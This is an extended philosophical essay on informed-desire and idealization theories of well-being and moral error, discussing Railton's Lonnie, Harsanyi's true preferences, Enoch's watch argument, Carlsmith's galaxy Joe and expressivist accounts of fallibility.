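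Railton also wants this notion of "better" to help explain how people fare. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men drank what they wanted, but only Tad's wants matched his interests. Tad's belief that they matched would not explain his recovery, since Lonnie could believe the same of his own wants and still drink milk.

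People can learn to want what is good for them without understanding why. Lonnie feels worse after drinking the milk. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, drinks several bottles that day and wakes up much better. After more trips like this, he comes to dislike milk and to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton expects trial and error to work reasonably well for basic needs, because creatures that never came to want what they needed would not have survived long. He expects it to work less well when the effects are indirect, and accepts that someone may live a normal life without discovering some of his most fundamental interests.

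A sceptic may say that rehydration explains Tad's recovery and that "good for him" adds nothing. Railton answers by comparing a person's interests to valence, an atom's capacity to form chemical bonds. Physics can account for valence, but chemists still use it to explain how substances combine. The comparison holds only if people's interests also support general explanations. That seems likely for thirst, but Tad's case is little evidence that it is true of careers or marriages.

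### True preferences and desired desires

The economist John Harsanyi draws a similar distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. A person's manifest preferences are those he shows in his observed behaviour, including any based on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotions that greatly hinder rational choice. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally.

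Harsanyi also defends preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. On this principle, if we tell a man that what he wants is bad for him, we must mean that it conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level. This suggests that he already has the deeper preferences, but the definition says only that he would have them under better conditions, so they are idealized and may not describe any ranking he has now. Economists who try to purify preferences face the same ambiguity. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi calls these idealized preferences "informed preferences" and acknowledges that they are theoretical constructs.

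In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis offered a third definition (Lewis, 2009, *Dispositional theories of value*). On his account, a thing of the right kind counts as a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A smoker who desires cigarettes may wish that he didn't. If he would still wish this after vividly and accurately imagining life with and without them, he does not value smoking in Lewis's sense.

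| | Who judges | Conditions | What they are asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | The person himself | All relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, a suitable state of mind | What do you prefer? |
| Lewis | "We", a group he has to specify | Full imaginative acquaintance | What do you desire to desire? |
| Railton | The person himself | Full information, unlimited reasoning and imagination | What would you want your ordinary self to seek if you were in his place? |

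All three definitions can be applied to a drug addict. If he decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, Harsanyi counts giving it up as his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the urge. If he carefully reaches the opposite conclusion, Harsanyi accepts that too. Railton's adviser would take the addict's weak will into account and might tell him to stay with his sister, which someone with the adviser's self-control would not need to do.

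Lewis would ask whether the addict wants to have his craving. The philosopher David Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Michael Smith has objected to this kind of test. Smith thinks that a theory that bases a person's reasons on his desires has no ground for favouring a desire about desires over a stronger one. The addict's wish to lose his craving is one more desire, and it may be a weak one.

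Harsanyi also requires informed preferences to be genuine. Some people pretend to have a fashionable preference until they convince themselves it is real, and they may end up not knowing what they really prefer. More facts about opera would not help someone who has talked himself into believing he likes it, because he needs to learn about himself. Railton's adviser has both kinds of information, since he knows Lonnie's psychology as well as the properties of milk.

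### Petrol in the gin bottle

An adviser can often help someone without changing what they ultimately want. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix the tonic with petrol, which he takes for gin. When he learns what is in the bottle, he will put it down and still want gin. Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron doesn't know that medicine A is best, so he asks for medicine B, which will not work. He wants to get well both before and after he learns that A is best.

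Both men are mistaken about the means to something they want. We can correct them by taking the aim from the person and the facts from elsewhere, as we did with the smoker who misjudged how harmful cigarettes were. Lonnie's mistake is mostly of this kind too, because he very much wants to settle his stomach.

Changes in what someone wants for its own sake are harder to justify. Sobel imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it if he tried it. We could say that he has always wanted to enjoy his food and that pineapple is a means to this. But people also want things other than enjoyment. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment. Suppose more information had led Freud to care less about clear thought and more about comfort, without showing him a better means to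 anything he already wanted. We could not defend his new preference as a better way to achieve his old aim.

The philosopher Donald Hubin avoids this problem by counting only what a person actually wants for its own sake. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. If she married him and was disappointed, Hubin could take her disappointment as a sign that she had never wanted the marriage for its own sake. Like the flat-hunter, she would have been wrong about a preference she already had. This may be true, but she might also be disappointed because she had wanted the marriage for its own sake and later stopped wanting it.

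### Too many lives for one adviser

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare a few drinks, but an adviser who is to say which life would be best for someone would have to know what each possible life would be like for that person. In the 1990s, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that one person may be unable to know this about every life. For example, a nun's contentment and a gambler's excitement may depend on temperaments that exclude each other. An adviser with only one of these temperaments would not appreciate the other life, and an adviser with a mixture of both might not experience either life as the nun or the gambler would.

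The order in which the adviser experiences things may also affect her verdict. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Once a person has had one, she can't find out what any other kiss would have been like as her first.

Order causes less trouble when people taste ice cream. Suppose a woman would rate vanilla at 7 and pistachio at 6, but takes 2 points off whichever she tastes second because she is less hungry by then. If she tastes vanilla first, she rates vanilla 7 and pistachio 4, and if she tastes pistachio first, she rates pistachio 6 and vanilla 5. We can have her taste them in both orders on different days and average the ratings, which gives vanilla 6 and pistachio 5.

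Averaging works here because her fullness is not part of either flavour and lowers both ratings equally. When she samples whole lives, the order can change the experience itself. Life in a monastery is different for someone who has spent ten years at parties than for someone who has known nothing else. Five lives can come in 120 orders, and we would have to justify giving them all the same weight.

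A defender could let the adviser forget each life before she lives the next, so that every first kiss feels like her first. But she has to remember all the lives to compare them, and by then she remembers many kisses. Even if she recalls her earlier innocence accurately, she may judge it as an experienced person would.

In Lewis's version, the adviser only has to imagine the lives accurately, and she can do so in any order. This helps with experiences such as a first kiss, which a person can have only once. But a gambler may be no better at imagining a nun's contentment than at feeling it.

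Railton could reply that the adviser's wish doesn't make anything good for Lonnie, so it doesn't matter if no such adviser could exist. The facts in the reduction basis would still be true. But some facts about Lonnie, such as his shoe size, are true and have no bearing on what is good for him. Railton identifies the relevant facts as those that would lead the adviser to his verdict, so if there could be no verdict comparing two lives, it is unclear which facts would make one of them better.

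The most promising reply is to ask less of the adviser. Harsanyi's definition requires only relevant information, and a few facts are enough to choose between milk and clear fluids. If two lives are so different that nobody could appreciate both, we could say that neither is better for the person, just as Bernheim and Rangel left cake and fruit unranked. The adviser would then have no advice about some of the most important decisions people make. Sobel does not claim to have answered the objection he helped to raise, but he still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being.

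### Why check the battery?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealized desires always give the right answer. He asks why anyone who thinks that a person's desires make things good for her should want to improve those desires first.

His argument applies to subjectivism about well-being, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for it. On this view, her desire makes the thing good for her. If it only indicated that the thing was good for her, as a thermometer indicates a fever, something else would make it good.

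Enoch compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time may check her watch's battery or have the mechanism cleaned. This makes sense because the time does not depend on her watch. But if whatever her watch showed became the correct time, the watch could never be wrong, and she would have no reason to change a weak battery to make it more accurate.

If clear fluids were good for Lonnie whatever he wanted, giving him full information would make his desires better evidence of what was good for him. But subjectivists say that things are good for him because he desires them. On that view, it is hard to see why his actual desires should be replaced with those of Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart.

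This is close to the circularity problem. If Lonnie's desires define what is better for him, it is hard to see how a change in those desires could be a correction. Railton, Harsanyi and Lewis all treat some changes of attitude as improvements, and Enoch asks what justifies this.

The subjectivist could answer that idealizing the desires gives more plausible results. Enoch replies that we could in principle construct many theories with the same results, so a theory needs further support.

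She could also appeal to what people ordinarily do. Lewis suggested that when we are unsure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully, and trust our reaction more once we have. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth about value and that vivid imagination helps them find it. If so, they treat their desires as evidence of what is valuable, just as they treat an ordinary watch as evidence of the time.

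A subjectivist could instead say that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and propose a better concept that keeps what is useful in it. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat such a reformer. Sobel points out that this weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, since many leading subjectivists, including Lewis and Railton, present their theories as reforms.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists have a good reason to start with the desires people actually have. Railton thinks a person's good must suit or engage him and not be intolerably alien to him. According to Enoch, "him" has to mean the person as he actually is. The actual Lonnie wants milk, so subjectivists seem to turn to Lonnie-Plus's desires only because Lonnie's own desires give the wrong answer.

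### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel agrees with Enoch that idealization helps a person to see facts that already exist. But he means facts about what the options would be like, which need not include facts about value. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream can clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and have someone run the test so that neither of them knows which flavour is which. These precautions make sure that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. They don't assume that there is a right flavour for her to like.

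A desire can also respond to a mistaken idea of its object rather than to the object itself. If Lonnie wrongly imagines that the milk will soothe him, he wants milk as he imagines it. We often say that someone didn't really want a thing if she would stop wanting it once she knew what it was like. Sobel concludes that subjectivists have a reason of their own to favour informed desires, because these are more truly desires for their objects.

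A baking contest can show why this answers the watch argument. Suppose the winner is whichever cake the judge likes best. He can't choose the wrong winner, because his choice makes it the winner. We would still want him to taste every cake, and if he had a heavy cold, we would ask him to wait until he could taste them properly.

Sobel also rejects the claim that only a person's actual desires connect her with her good. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and few would refuse the advice because it might give them new desires. A reluctant addict may feel alienated from a craving he actually has, so counting all of a person's actual desires is a poor way to avoid an alien conception of her good.

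One of Sobel's other arguments is weaker. He doubts that philosophers chose full information to get answers they already wanted, because it is so difficult to know what a fully informed person would want. This may be true of whole lives, but readers can tell that milk is a bad idea for Lonnie without first working out what Lonnie-Plus would want.

The baking contest also shows that Sobel's justification has a limit. Suppose the judge has recovered from his cold but is in a foul temper and likes only the most bitter cake. He has tasted all the cakes accurately, so Sobel's argument gives us no reason to wait until he cheers up. Harsanyi might tell us to wait, because he requires a state of mind conducive to rational choice, but he would need a further argument for requiring it. Similarly, in the cafeteria, the office worker's ranking of the desserts depended on whether she was hungry, even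 after she had learned about the syrup.

Accurate information can also affect desires in ways that are hard to assess. The diner who pictured ant larvae squirming in her mouth was picturing something true. A perfect forecast of the meal might include both the squirming and the pleasant taste, and her disgust might still outweigh her enjoyment. Railton's adviser could feel the same disgust and still want her to eat the larvae, but only if he cared more about her pleasure or health than about avoiding disgust. He could not learn from the forecast which he should care about more.

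Sobel mentions another possible justification, based on the idea that reason is for discovering what is true. Desires are neither true nor false, but reason has influenced them as much as it can when a person forms them knowing all the facts. This could support Harsanyi's demand for careful thought. Hallvard Lillehammer objects that the justification relies on a normative notion, since it assumes that the more rational person's desires deserve authority. Sobel sets it aside because it doesn't match what subjectivists have asked for. Williams requires only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis requires only that she imagine accurately.

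### After Sobel's reply

Enoch was not persuaded. In his response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he observes that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses rarely count all of those responses. He could also ask Hubin why only the things people want for their own sake should matter.

Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

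If we ask the flat-hunter what she would want after living in every available flat, we may replace her present preferences with new ones, but if we ask her to add up the scores she has already given, we are trying to find out what she prefers now. The watch argument is no objection to checking her addition. Her weights and scores are facts that a hasty answer can get wrong, so she has a reason to improve the answer even if nothing beyond her own attitudes makes a flat better for her. But someone who had never wanted pineapple could not learn this way that he would love it.

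In *Subjectivism Without Desire* (2012), Dorsey defends a subjectivism based on what people believe is good instead of what they desire. The circularity problem is a particular risk for such a view, because a person's beliefs about her good would help make themselves true. If we required those beliefs to be coherent, she could still be wrong when they conflicted. But if her beliefs about herself were perfectly coherent and thoroughly mistaken, she might have nothing to correct.

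A comparison with colour suggests a different answer to Enoch. Suppose that being red is just a matter of looking red to people. A red coat may look brown under a street lamp, so a careful shopper takes it to the window. She can prefer daylight and still believe that redness depends on how things look. Similarly, what is good for a person could depend on her responses in particular conditions. But a society can choose daylight largely because a shared standard is convenient. Katherine, who wondered whether she wanted a second child, would hardly accept an answer based on conditions that other people had chosen for convenience.

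Sobel's justification is enough when a person is wrong about what an option would be like. Lonnie can be wrong about the milk because his self-model does not set the standard. The standard also doesn't require clear fluids to be good for him whatever he is like. This holds only if the information we give Lonnie-Plus excludes any separate fact about which drink is good for Lonnie. Otherwise he could just report that fact, and the theory would depend on an independent value after all. Railton and Sobel both avoid this problem, since Railton supplies facts about Lonnie and his situation, and Sobel facts about what the options are like.

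The requirement of a suitable state of mind is harder to defend. Suppose Harsanyi's addict thinks carefully while he craves the drug and decides that the pleasure is worth the harm. A month later, in a clinic, he thinks just as carefully and decides that it isn't. He knows from long experience what both conditions are like, so he has the same information both times. If we trust his verdict in the clinic because it is better for his health, we are assuming that health is better for him whatever he wants. If we trust it because he believes that craving distorts his judgment, we are relying on his self-model again, and while he craves the drug he may believe that being in the clinic distorts it.

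## Choosing how to reflect: whose standards decide what counts as improvement?

To choose between the addict's judgment in the clinic and his judgment while craving the drug, we have to decide which way of reflecting should count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of herself would value, but he came to doubt that anything makes one way of idealizing her the right one.

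Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in one place in its code. If we made Clippy more intelligent, we could check that line to make sure Clippy's values had not changed. But we would hardly need the improved Clippy as an adviser, because the line already specifies what Clippy values. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such line. Their beliefs, desires and habits form a tangle, and idealizing them is meant to turn the tangle into definite values. We therefore can't test a method of idealizing someone by checking that it preserves her values. We also can't test it against an independent truth, as we would test the watch in Enoch's comparison, because on this view there is no such truth.

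### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

A person with full information would have to hold far more in mind than a human brain can. Carlsmith therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something the present Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. The present Joe can create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

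Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that the present Joe can't appreciate, just as a five-year-old can't see why adults would sit through a string quartet. But if the enlargement had gone wrong and left him obsessed with worthless patterns, he would issue the same warning and be just as unable to explain it. The present Joe can't tell which of these has happened from galaxy Joe's confidence or the strangeness of his values. A series of Joes, each a little cleverer than the last and able to explain his values to the one before, would help. Without them, the present Joe knows only that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him.

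### A novel that makes people selfish

Another of Carlsmith's cases involves only an ordinary brain. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. She would now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had shown her a better way to live.

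Whether the change is insight or corruption depends partly on how the novel works. It might make her realise that she helps strangers mainly to impress her friends. Carlsmith describes a similar person, Betty, who would give up her favourite cause if she knew that her passion for it came from a wish to fit in. The altruist would then have learned something about herself, and that part of the change would be insight. But she would not have to become an egoist, because she could keep helping strangers and stop trying to impress anyone. If the novel merely dulled her sympathy through the charm of its heartless narrator, she would have learned nothing about herself, and it would be more natural to call the change corruption.

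One test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. If a hypnotist can make her love strangers or despise them at will, his success doesn't support either attitude. Carlsmith thinks the test has some force, but finds it both too strict and too lenient. People's attachment to whichever town they grow up in would fail it, though few would call this brainwashing. The novel may pass, because it may work only through what it says about selfishness, so no author could use the same means to turn readers into saints.

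### Nine voices and three ways of counting them

Perhaps one method of reflection is right for her whatever she thinks of it. Full information is the obvious candidate, since it would save her from mistakes about means, such as mixing her tonic with petrol. Carlsmith adds that a fully informed person has no reason to delay a decision in case she learns something new about the world.

But if she cannot work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she has now, it is hard to see how the remaining facts would help. Carlsmith also asks why the method should have authority over people when it seems to have none over animals. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would not ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy.

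Even with all the facts, the altruist would need some way to settle conflicts between her values. Carlsmith mentions a moral parliament, in which representatives of a person's different values debate and vote. Suppose she has inherited some money, and the nine members of her parliament, who know everything relevant, rank three ways of spending it.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
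|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Charity | Family | Travel |
| 3 | Travel | Family | Charity |
| 2 | Family | Travel | Charity |

If the option with the most first choices wins, she gives the money to charity. If the top two options go to a run-off, the two members who wanted to help her family switch to travel, which beats charity by 5 votes to 4. If the winner has to beat each of the other options head to head, she spends the money on her family, since that option beats charity by 5 to 4 and travel by 6 to 3. The members and their rankings are the same in all three cases, and no further fact about charity, travel or her family would show which way of counting is right.

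Methods from subjects that have right answers may not help an agent decide which values to adopt. Scientists, for example, often prefer simple theories. But if simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, that doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer simple values when there is no truth about values to find.

### Letting her choose the method

The altruist could use whichever method she prefers. If she thinks the option with the most first choices should win, the money goes to charity. Letting her choose the method is attractive because nobody else's idea of good reflection decides what she values.

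Carlsmith points out that she may be as divided about methods as she is about money. If she is, she needs another method to settle that conflict, like a committee that decides to vote on its voting system using the best voting system. If she has a settled opinion about how to reflect, that opinion is part of her current self-model, so the proposal makes it right by definition. Armstrong's definition did the same for a person's opinions about which of her impulses are errors. The circularity problem therefore returns.

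It is also unclear why her opinion about methods should overrule everything else she cares about. When she sees that counting first choices would leave her family with nothing, she might reasonably doubt the method instead of giving up on her family. Carlsmith thinks people do reason this way. They judge a method partly by its results, which they could not do if their opinion of the method were beyond question.

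Some methods of reflection also prevent people from discovering that the methods are faulty. A member of a sect may sincerely believe that he should reflect by rereading the founder's works and avoiding anyone who has left. If his own attitudes determine the right method, this is the right method for him.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The last condition depends on people's actual wishes about themselves. The landlord who was soft on his tenants wished he were hard-headed, so extrapolating his volition might remove his sympathy for them as well as his ignorance.

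### Every method elects itself

To claim that the sect member would reject his method if he reflected properly, we would have to explain what proper reflection is. Defining it as whatever he would choose after reflecting properly would be circular.

A minimal requirement, that a person who used a method would go on to endorse it, would rule out little. Suppose the parliament's nine members now vote on how to count votes, and each ranks the three methods by the results they would give. Those who want the money to go to charity will favour counting first choices, and likewise for the other members, so the rankings of the methods match the rankings in the table. Each method then wins when it is used to count the votes. Counting first choices, for example, wins by 4 votes to 3 and 2. Similarly, the novel's readers will be glad they read it, and Carlsmith suspects that someone who could brainwash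 him into maximizing paperclips could also make him think of the brainwashing as seeing the light.

Another response is to keep adding checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. These limits would be sensible if he only wanted advice better than his own opinion, but here the method has to define what is valuable for him, and wherever he stops, a longer check might have found a mistake.

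An endless series of checks can still give an agent an answer. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) describes a hall of imaginary observers, some better informed than others and some more sensitive. Suppose the altruist most admires Irene. Irene thinks she would do better to be like Jon, and Jon thinks the same of Karen. The series may end with Edna, who is content as she is, or it may go on for ever or lead back to Irene. If it goes on for ever, the altruist has an answer as long as everyone from some point onwards agrees on one. If it runs in a circle, she can rely on whatever all its members accept. She is left without an answer only if the verdict keeps changing.

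This reply to the regress depends on where the series of observers starts and which route it takes. Bex-Priestley notes that many observers who are content as they are would be unadmirable people simply set in their ways. Irene might also equally admire two people who would lead the altruist to different conclusions. One series could end with a devoted nurse and another with a contented egoist, and every later member of each series would confirm that series' verdict.

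### Deciding whom to trust

Carlsmith considers the hope that nearly all reasonable methods of reflection would lead a person to much the same values. Even if they didn't, he thinks they would probably agree on something. Hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so this would be a mistake for him. We can say so without knowing exactly which selves count, just as we can call someone bald without knowing how many hairs are too many. This is plausible about bricks, but the selves agree partly because of which ones we have chosen to count. A bang on the head could produce a Carlsmith who devotes himself to eating bricks, and we leave him out because we have already decided that a bang on the head is not a good way to reflect.

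The altruist already cares about strangers, and if she defers to reflection and follows an arbitrary method to its end, she may give up something she thinks worth defending. Someone might still tell her that she has nothing to lose, because she will learn something important if the different methods converge, and all the outcomes are equally good if they don't. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument answered that this is true only of a person whose values are still largely unformed.

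Carlsmith also thinks that a person who always defers to her idealized self would get stuck if she became that self. Suppose she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. To find out what she should do, she asks what she would do. But she would do what she should, so she is back where she started. She can leave this loop only by making a choice, not by predicting what she would choose.

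Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, throughout their reflection as well as at the end. They can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can treat many imaginary versions of themselves as advisers. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a good deal. If it built a civilization of ghosts whose ideas he could no longer follow, he would trust it less, and how much to trust it would be up to him. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

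This avoids giving unlimited authority to a machine-like procedure, but it revives the circularity problem on a smaller scale. Carlsmith says a choice that creates a standard is in a sense infallible. Another commenter thought "infallible" was the wrong word, because we wouldn't call someone's taste in food infallible when there is nothing for it to be right about. That description is better, but it means that if the altruist reads the novel and later regrets it, she can't say she was wrong to trust it unless she has some standard that her choice did not create. Carlsmith admits he has no full account of how a choice that creates a standard differs from an arbitrary one.

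### "I may be wrong" without moral facts

Philosophers who study moral judgement have worked on the same problem. Expressivists hold that when someone judges that stealing is wrong, she expresses a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Yet people often say things like "I believe eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken." A belief that the cat is on the mat is mistaken if the cat is somewhere else, but it is less clear how disapproval can be mistaken.

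Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists are entitled to talk about moral truth and error as everyone else does, a project he calls quasi-realism. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he says he admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. People who lack these qualities form bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume he never does. When he worries that he is mistaken, he is worrying that he would change his mind if he had more of these qualities.

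Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this account leaves one kind of error unexplained. The philosopher Bob Beddor's example of Ava, a student who has just finished a term paper against eating meat, can illustrate Egan's argument.

1. A belief is stable if no series of changes that the believer would endorse as improvements would lead her to give it up.
2. Other people can have stable moral beliefs that are mistaken.
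3. On Blackburn's account, Ava's belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
4. When Ava considers her own case, the improvements are the changes that she would endorse.
5. So if Ava's belief is stable, it is not mistaken.
6. Ava therefore knows, without examining her reasons, that she is immune to an error that other people can make.
7. But Ava has no such advantage over everyone else.

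The last two statements contradict each other. The usual example for step 2 is a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks torturing people is the thing to do. No change he would welcome could persuade him otherwise. Ava can say he is wrong because she judges him by her own standards. But she has only those standards to judge herself by, so she can't find a fault in herself that they would never reveal.

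This repeats the circular definition of "better", with an improved self-model in place of the present one. On Blackburn's account, Ava can still be wrong about many of her present opinions, because the account protects only those that would survive everything she would call an improvement. But if the novel left the altruist with a stable belief in egoism, the same reasoning would protect that belief once she held it.

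"Series of changes" is also ambiguous. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) distinguishes changes a person would approve of now, changes she would approve of when she made each one, and changes she would approve of looking back. Suppose Ava would now approve of studying philosophy but not of joining a monastery. Studying philosophy would lead her to approve of joining, and life in the monastery would lead her to drop her belief about meat. The belief survives every series she approves of now, but not every series whose steps she would approve of at the time. Ridge thinks Egan's argument requires the second reading, because a person has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense. On that reading, however, a person can approve of every step towards an outlook that would appal her today.

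### Improvements, and what one takes for improvements

Blackburn rejects step 4 in his reply, *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009). He agrees that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denies that it is true if nothing the believer could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. Ava may be too stubborn or too dull to recognise a real improvement, so even her stable beliefs may be wrong.

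This is a fair correction of Egan's wording, but we still need to know what makes a change a real improvement. Blackburn says that replacing a false belief with the truth is an improvement. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, objects that Blackburn can then no longer explain worries about error in other terms, because he explains a mistaken belief as one that would not survive improvement, and he counts getting rid of mistakes as part of improvement.

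Sebastian Köhler raised a further problem in 2015. As Bex-Priestley explains it, an expressivist has to describe the state of mind of someone, such as Ava, who thinks "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." On Blackburn's account, Ava would have to approve of some better-placed observer and think that this observer might disagree with her. But if she approves of being like that observer, she would endorse a change that made her so. Her belief might not survive that change, which contradicts her thought that it is stable.

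Ridge tries to remove the contradiction by distinguishing "would" from "could". We can say that a pen would fall if someone dropped it, while admitting that it could fail to fall. Ava can likewise think that her belief would survive every improvement, while admitting that it could fail to and so could be mistaken. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, answers that this still doesn't let her think that the belief could be both stable and mistaken, just as the pen could not both fall and not fall. Ava can easily think that Caligula's belief could be both stable and mistaken, so the difference between her and other people remains.

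Beddor thinks that "I might be mistaken" expresses uncertainty, just as "It might be raining" does, and he no longer tries to explain Ava's doubt through idealization. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 0.7 chance that her belief would survive idealization. She is 90% confident that eating meat is wrong if the belief would survive, and 50% confident if it would not. Her overall confidence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Even if her belief would survive, she has 10% doubt, which Blackburn's account could not explain.

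Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements are attitudes, have to explain what it is to be 90% confident in one. Beddor answers that Ava's confidence depends on how strongly she is committed to having reactions such as blame. He can separate her confidence from the seriousness of the wrong, because she may be strongly committed to blaming meat-eaters mildly, or weakly committed to blaming them severely.

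His account shows that Ava's doubt is coherent, which is all he set out to show. But it doesn't identify anything that would make her belief mistaken, and it doesn't help the altruist decide whether the novel would improve her. She can be 90% confident in her altruism and still not know what would make her wrong.

Bex-Priestley instead accepts that an expressivist cannot coherently think that she is fundamentally mistaken. He argues that ordinary moral thinking doesn't need this thought and is better off without it, since it is the sceptic's suspicion that even our best efforts would lead us astray. Gamester agrees that Ava can reasonably think someone else is open to errors she would avoid when there is a good reason for the difference, such as her being better informed and more coherent. But if his outlook is no worse than hers by her own standards, she can't claim this advantage merely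 because her outlook is hers.

James Lenman's *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats the problem as one of avoiding the vice of smugness. Gamester reports Lenman's example of the Others, clever beings on a distant planet whose moral beliefs seem horrible to us. Lenman sees no point in announcing that we are right and they are wrong, because we are not trying to live with them. Gamester replies that if they came to Earth, we would have to say something, and our disagreement with them would be the same as before.

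Gamester's solution is to give other reasonable outlooks the same standing as one's own. He starts with a person who improves her outlook step by step, using the standards she holds at each stage. Her possible improvements favour a judgement if, whatever stage she reaches, she either holds that judgement permanently or could still come to do so. He then pools her possible improvements with those of everyone whose outlook she would, after successful inquiry, consider reasonable. A judgement is determinately correct if the whole pool favours it. If two reasonable people would end up disagreeing permanently, neither is determinately right, so neither has an unfair advantage.

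Leaving other people aside, suppose the altruist approves, by her own standards, of both reading the novel and working in a hospice. If she reads the novel first, she becomes an egoist for good, and if she works in the hospice first, she remains an altruist for good. On Gamester's account, it is then indeterminate whether she should be an altruist, which seems reasonable. But suppose instead that every route she would approve of eventually leads to the novel, and that it always makes her a permanent egoist. Egoism would then be determinately correct by her standards, and her present horror at it would be an error. Anyone who still suspects that the novel corrupts her needs a reason to reject one of the steps.

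Gamester accepts that widespread permanent disagreement would leave many moral questions indeterminate. But he suspects such disagreement is rare, and that people who think eating meat is permissible could in principle change their minds by improving themselves. This is hard to check, because nobody has followed a person through all the improvements she might make.

### Measuring a ruler with itself

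Blackburn uses an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath to defend judging some of our standards by others. Sailors repairing their ship at sea replace one plank while standing on the rest. Gamester prefers this picture to a hierarchy in which each standard is judged by a higher one, because the hierarchy would either go on forever or end in a standard that nothing judges.

People rely on circles like this without much trouble. Someone who doubts her eyesight uses her eyes to read an optician's chart. The circle is harmless because she can fail the test, since she will misread some of the letters if she needs glasses. A badly printed 30-centimetre ruler, by contrast, will always measure 30 centimetres when checked against itself. A tape measure may be inaccurate too, but comparing it with the ruler can at least reveal a discrepancy.

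The egoist's approval of the novel doesn't show that it improved her, because the novel gave her the values by which she now judges it. A novel that made people devote their lives to collecting helium would win the same approval from them. The altruist's disapproval beforehand is not much better evidence, since she would object to any book that threatened her altruism, however wise it was.

A more useful test would rely on something she cared about before reading the novel and still cares about, and that could have counted against the change. Suppose she has always valued honesty and her friendship with her brother. The novel did not give her these standards, and they count against its effect on her if she now lies to him about why she never visits. They count in its favour if she has stopped secretly resenting the people she helps and has become more honest with her brother. The smoker's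 correction passed a similar test, because it was an improvement by both the objective he had believed he had and the one he really had.

Conflicts between her values can also reveal a mistake. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't be right about all three, whatever his self-model contains. But he could become consistent by giving up any one of them, so consistency alone doesn't determine which one he should give up.

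Revising one's values slowly is no safeguard by itself. Suppose the altruist gives $300 a month to charity and reads the novel one chapter at a time. Each of its 60 chapters persuades her to give 3% less, and each cut seems sensible. By the end she gives $48. If she only compares herself with who she was a chapter ago, she may never notice anything she would call a loss. She also needs to compare the last stage with the first, and ask whether she could defend the $48 using values that she held at the beginning and still holds. Galaxy Joe can't currently pass this test. That doesn't prove he is corrupt, but it gives the present Joe a good reason not to hand over the puppies.

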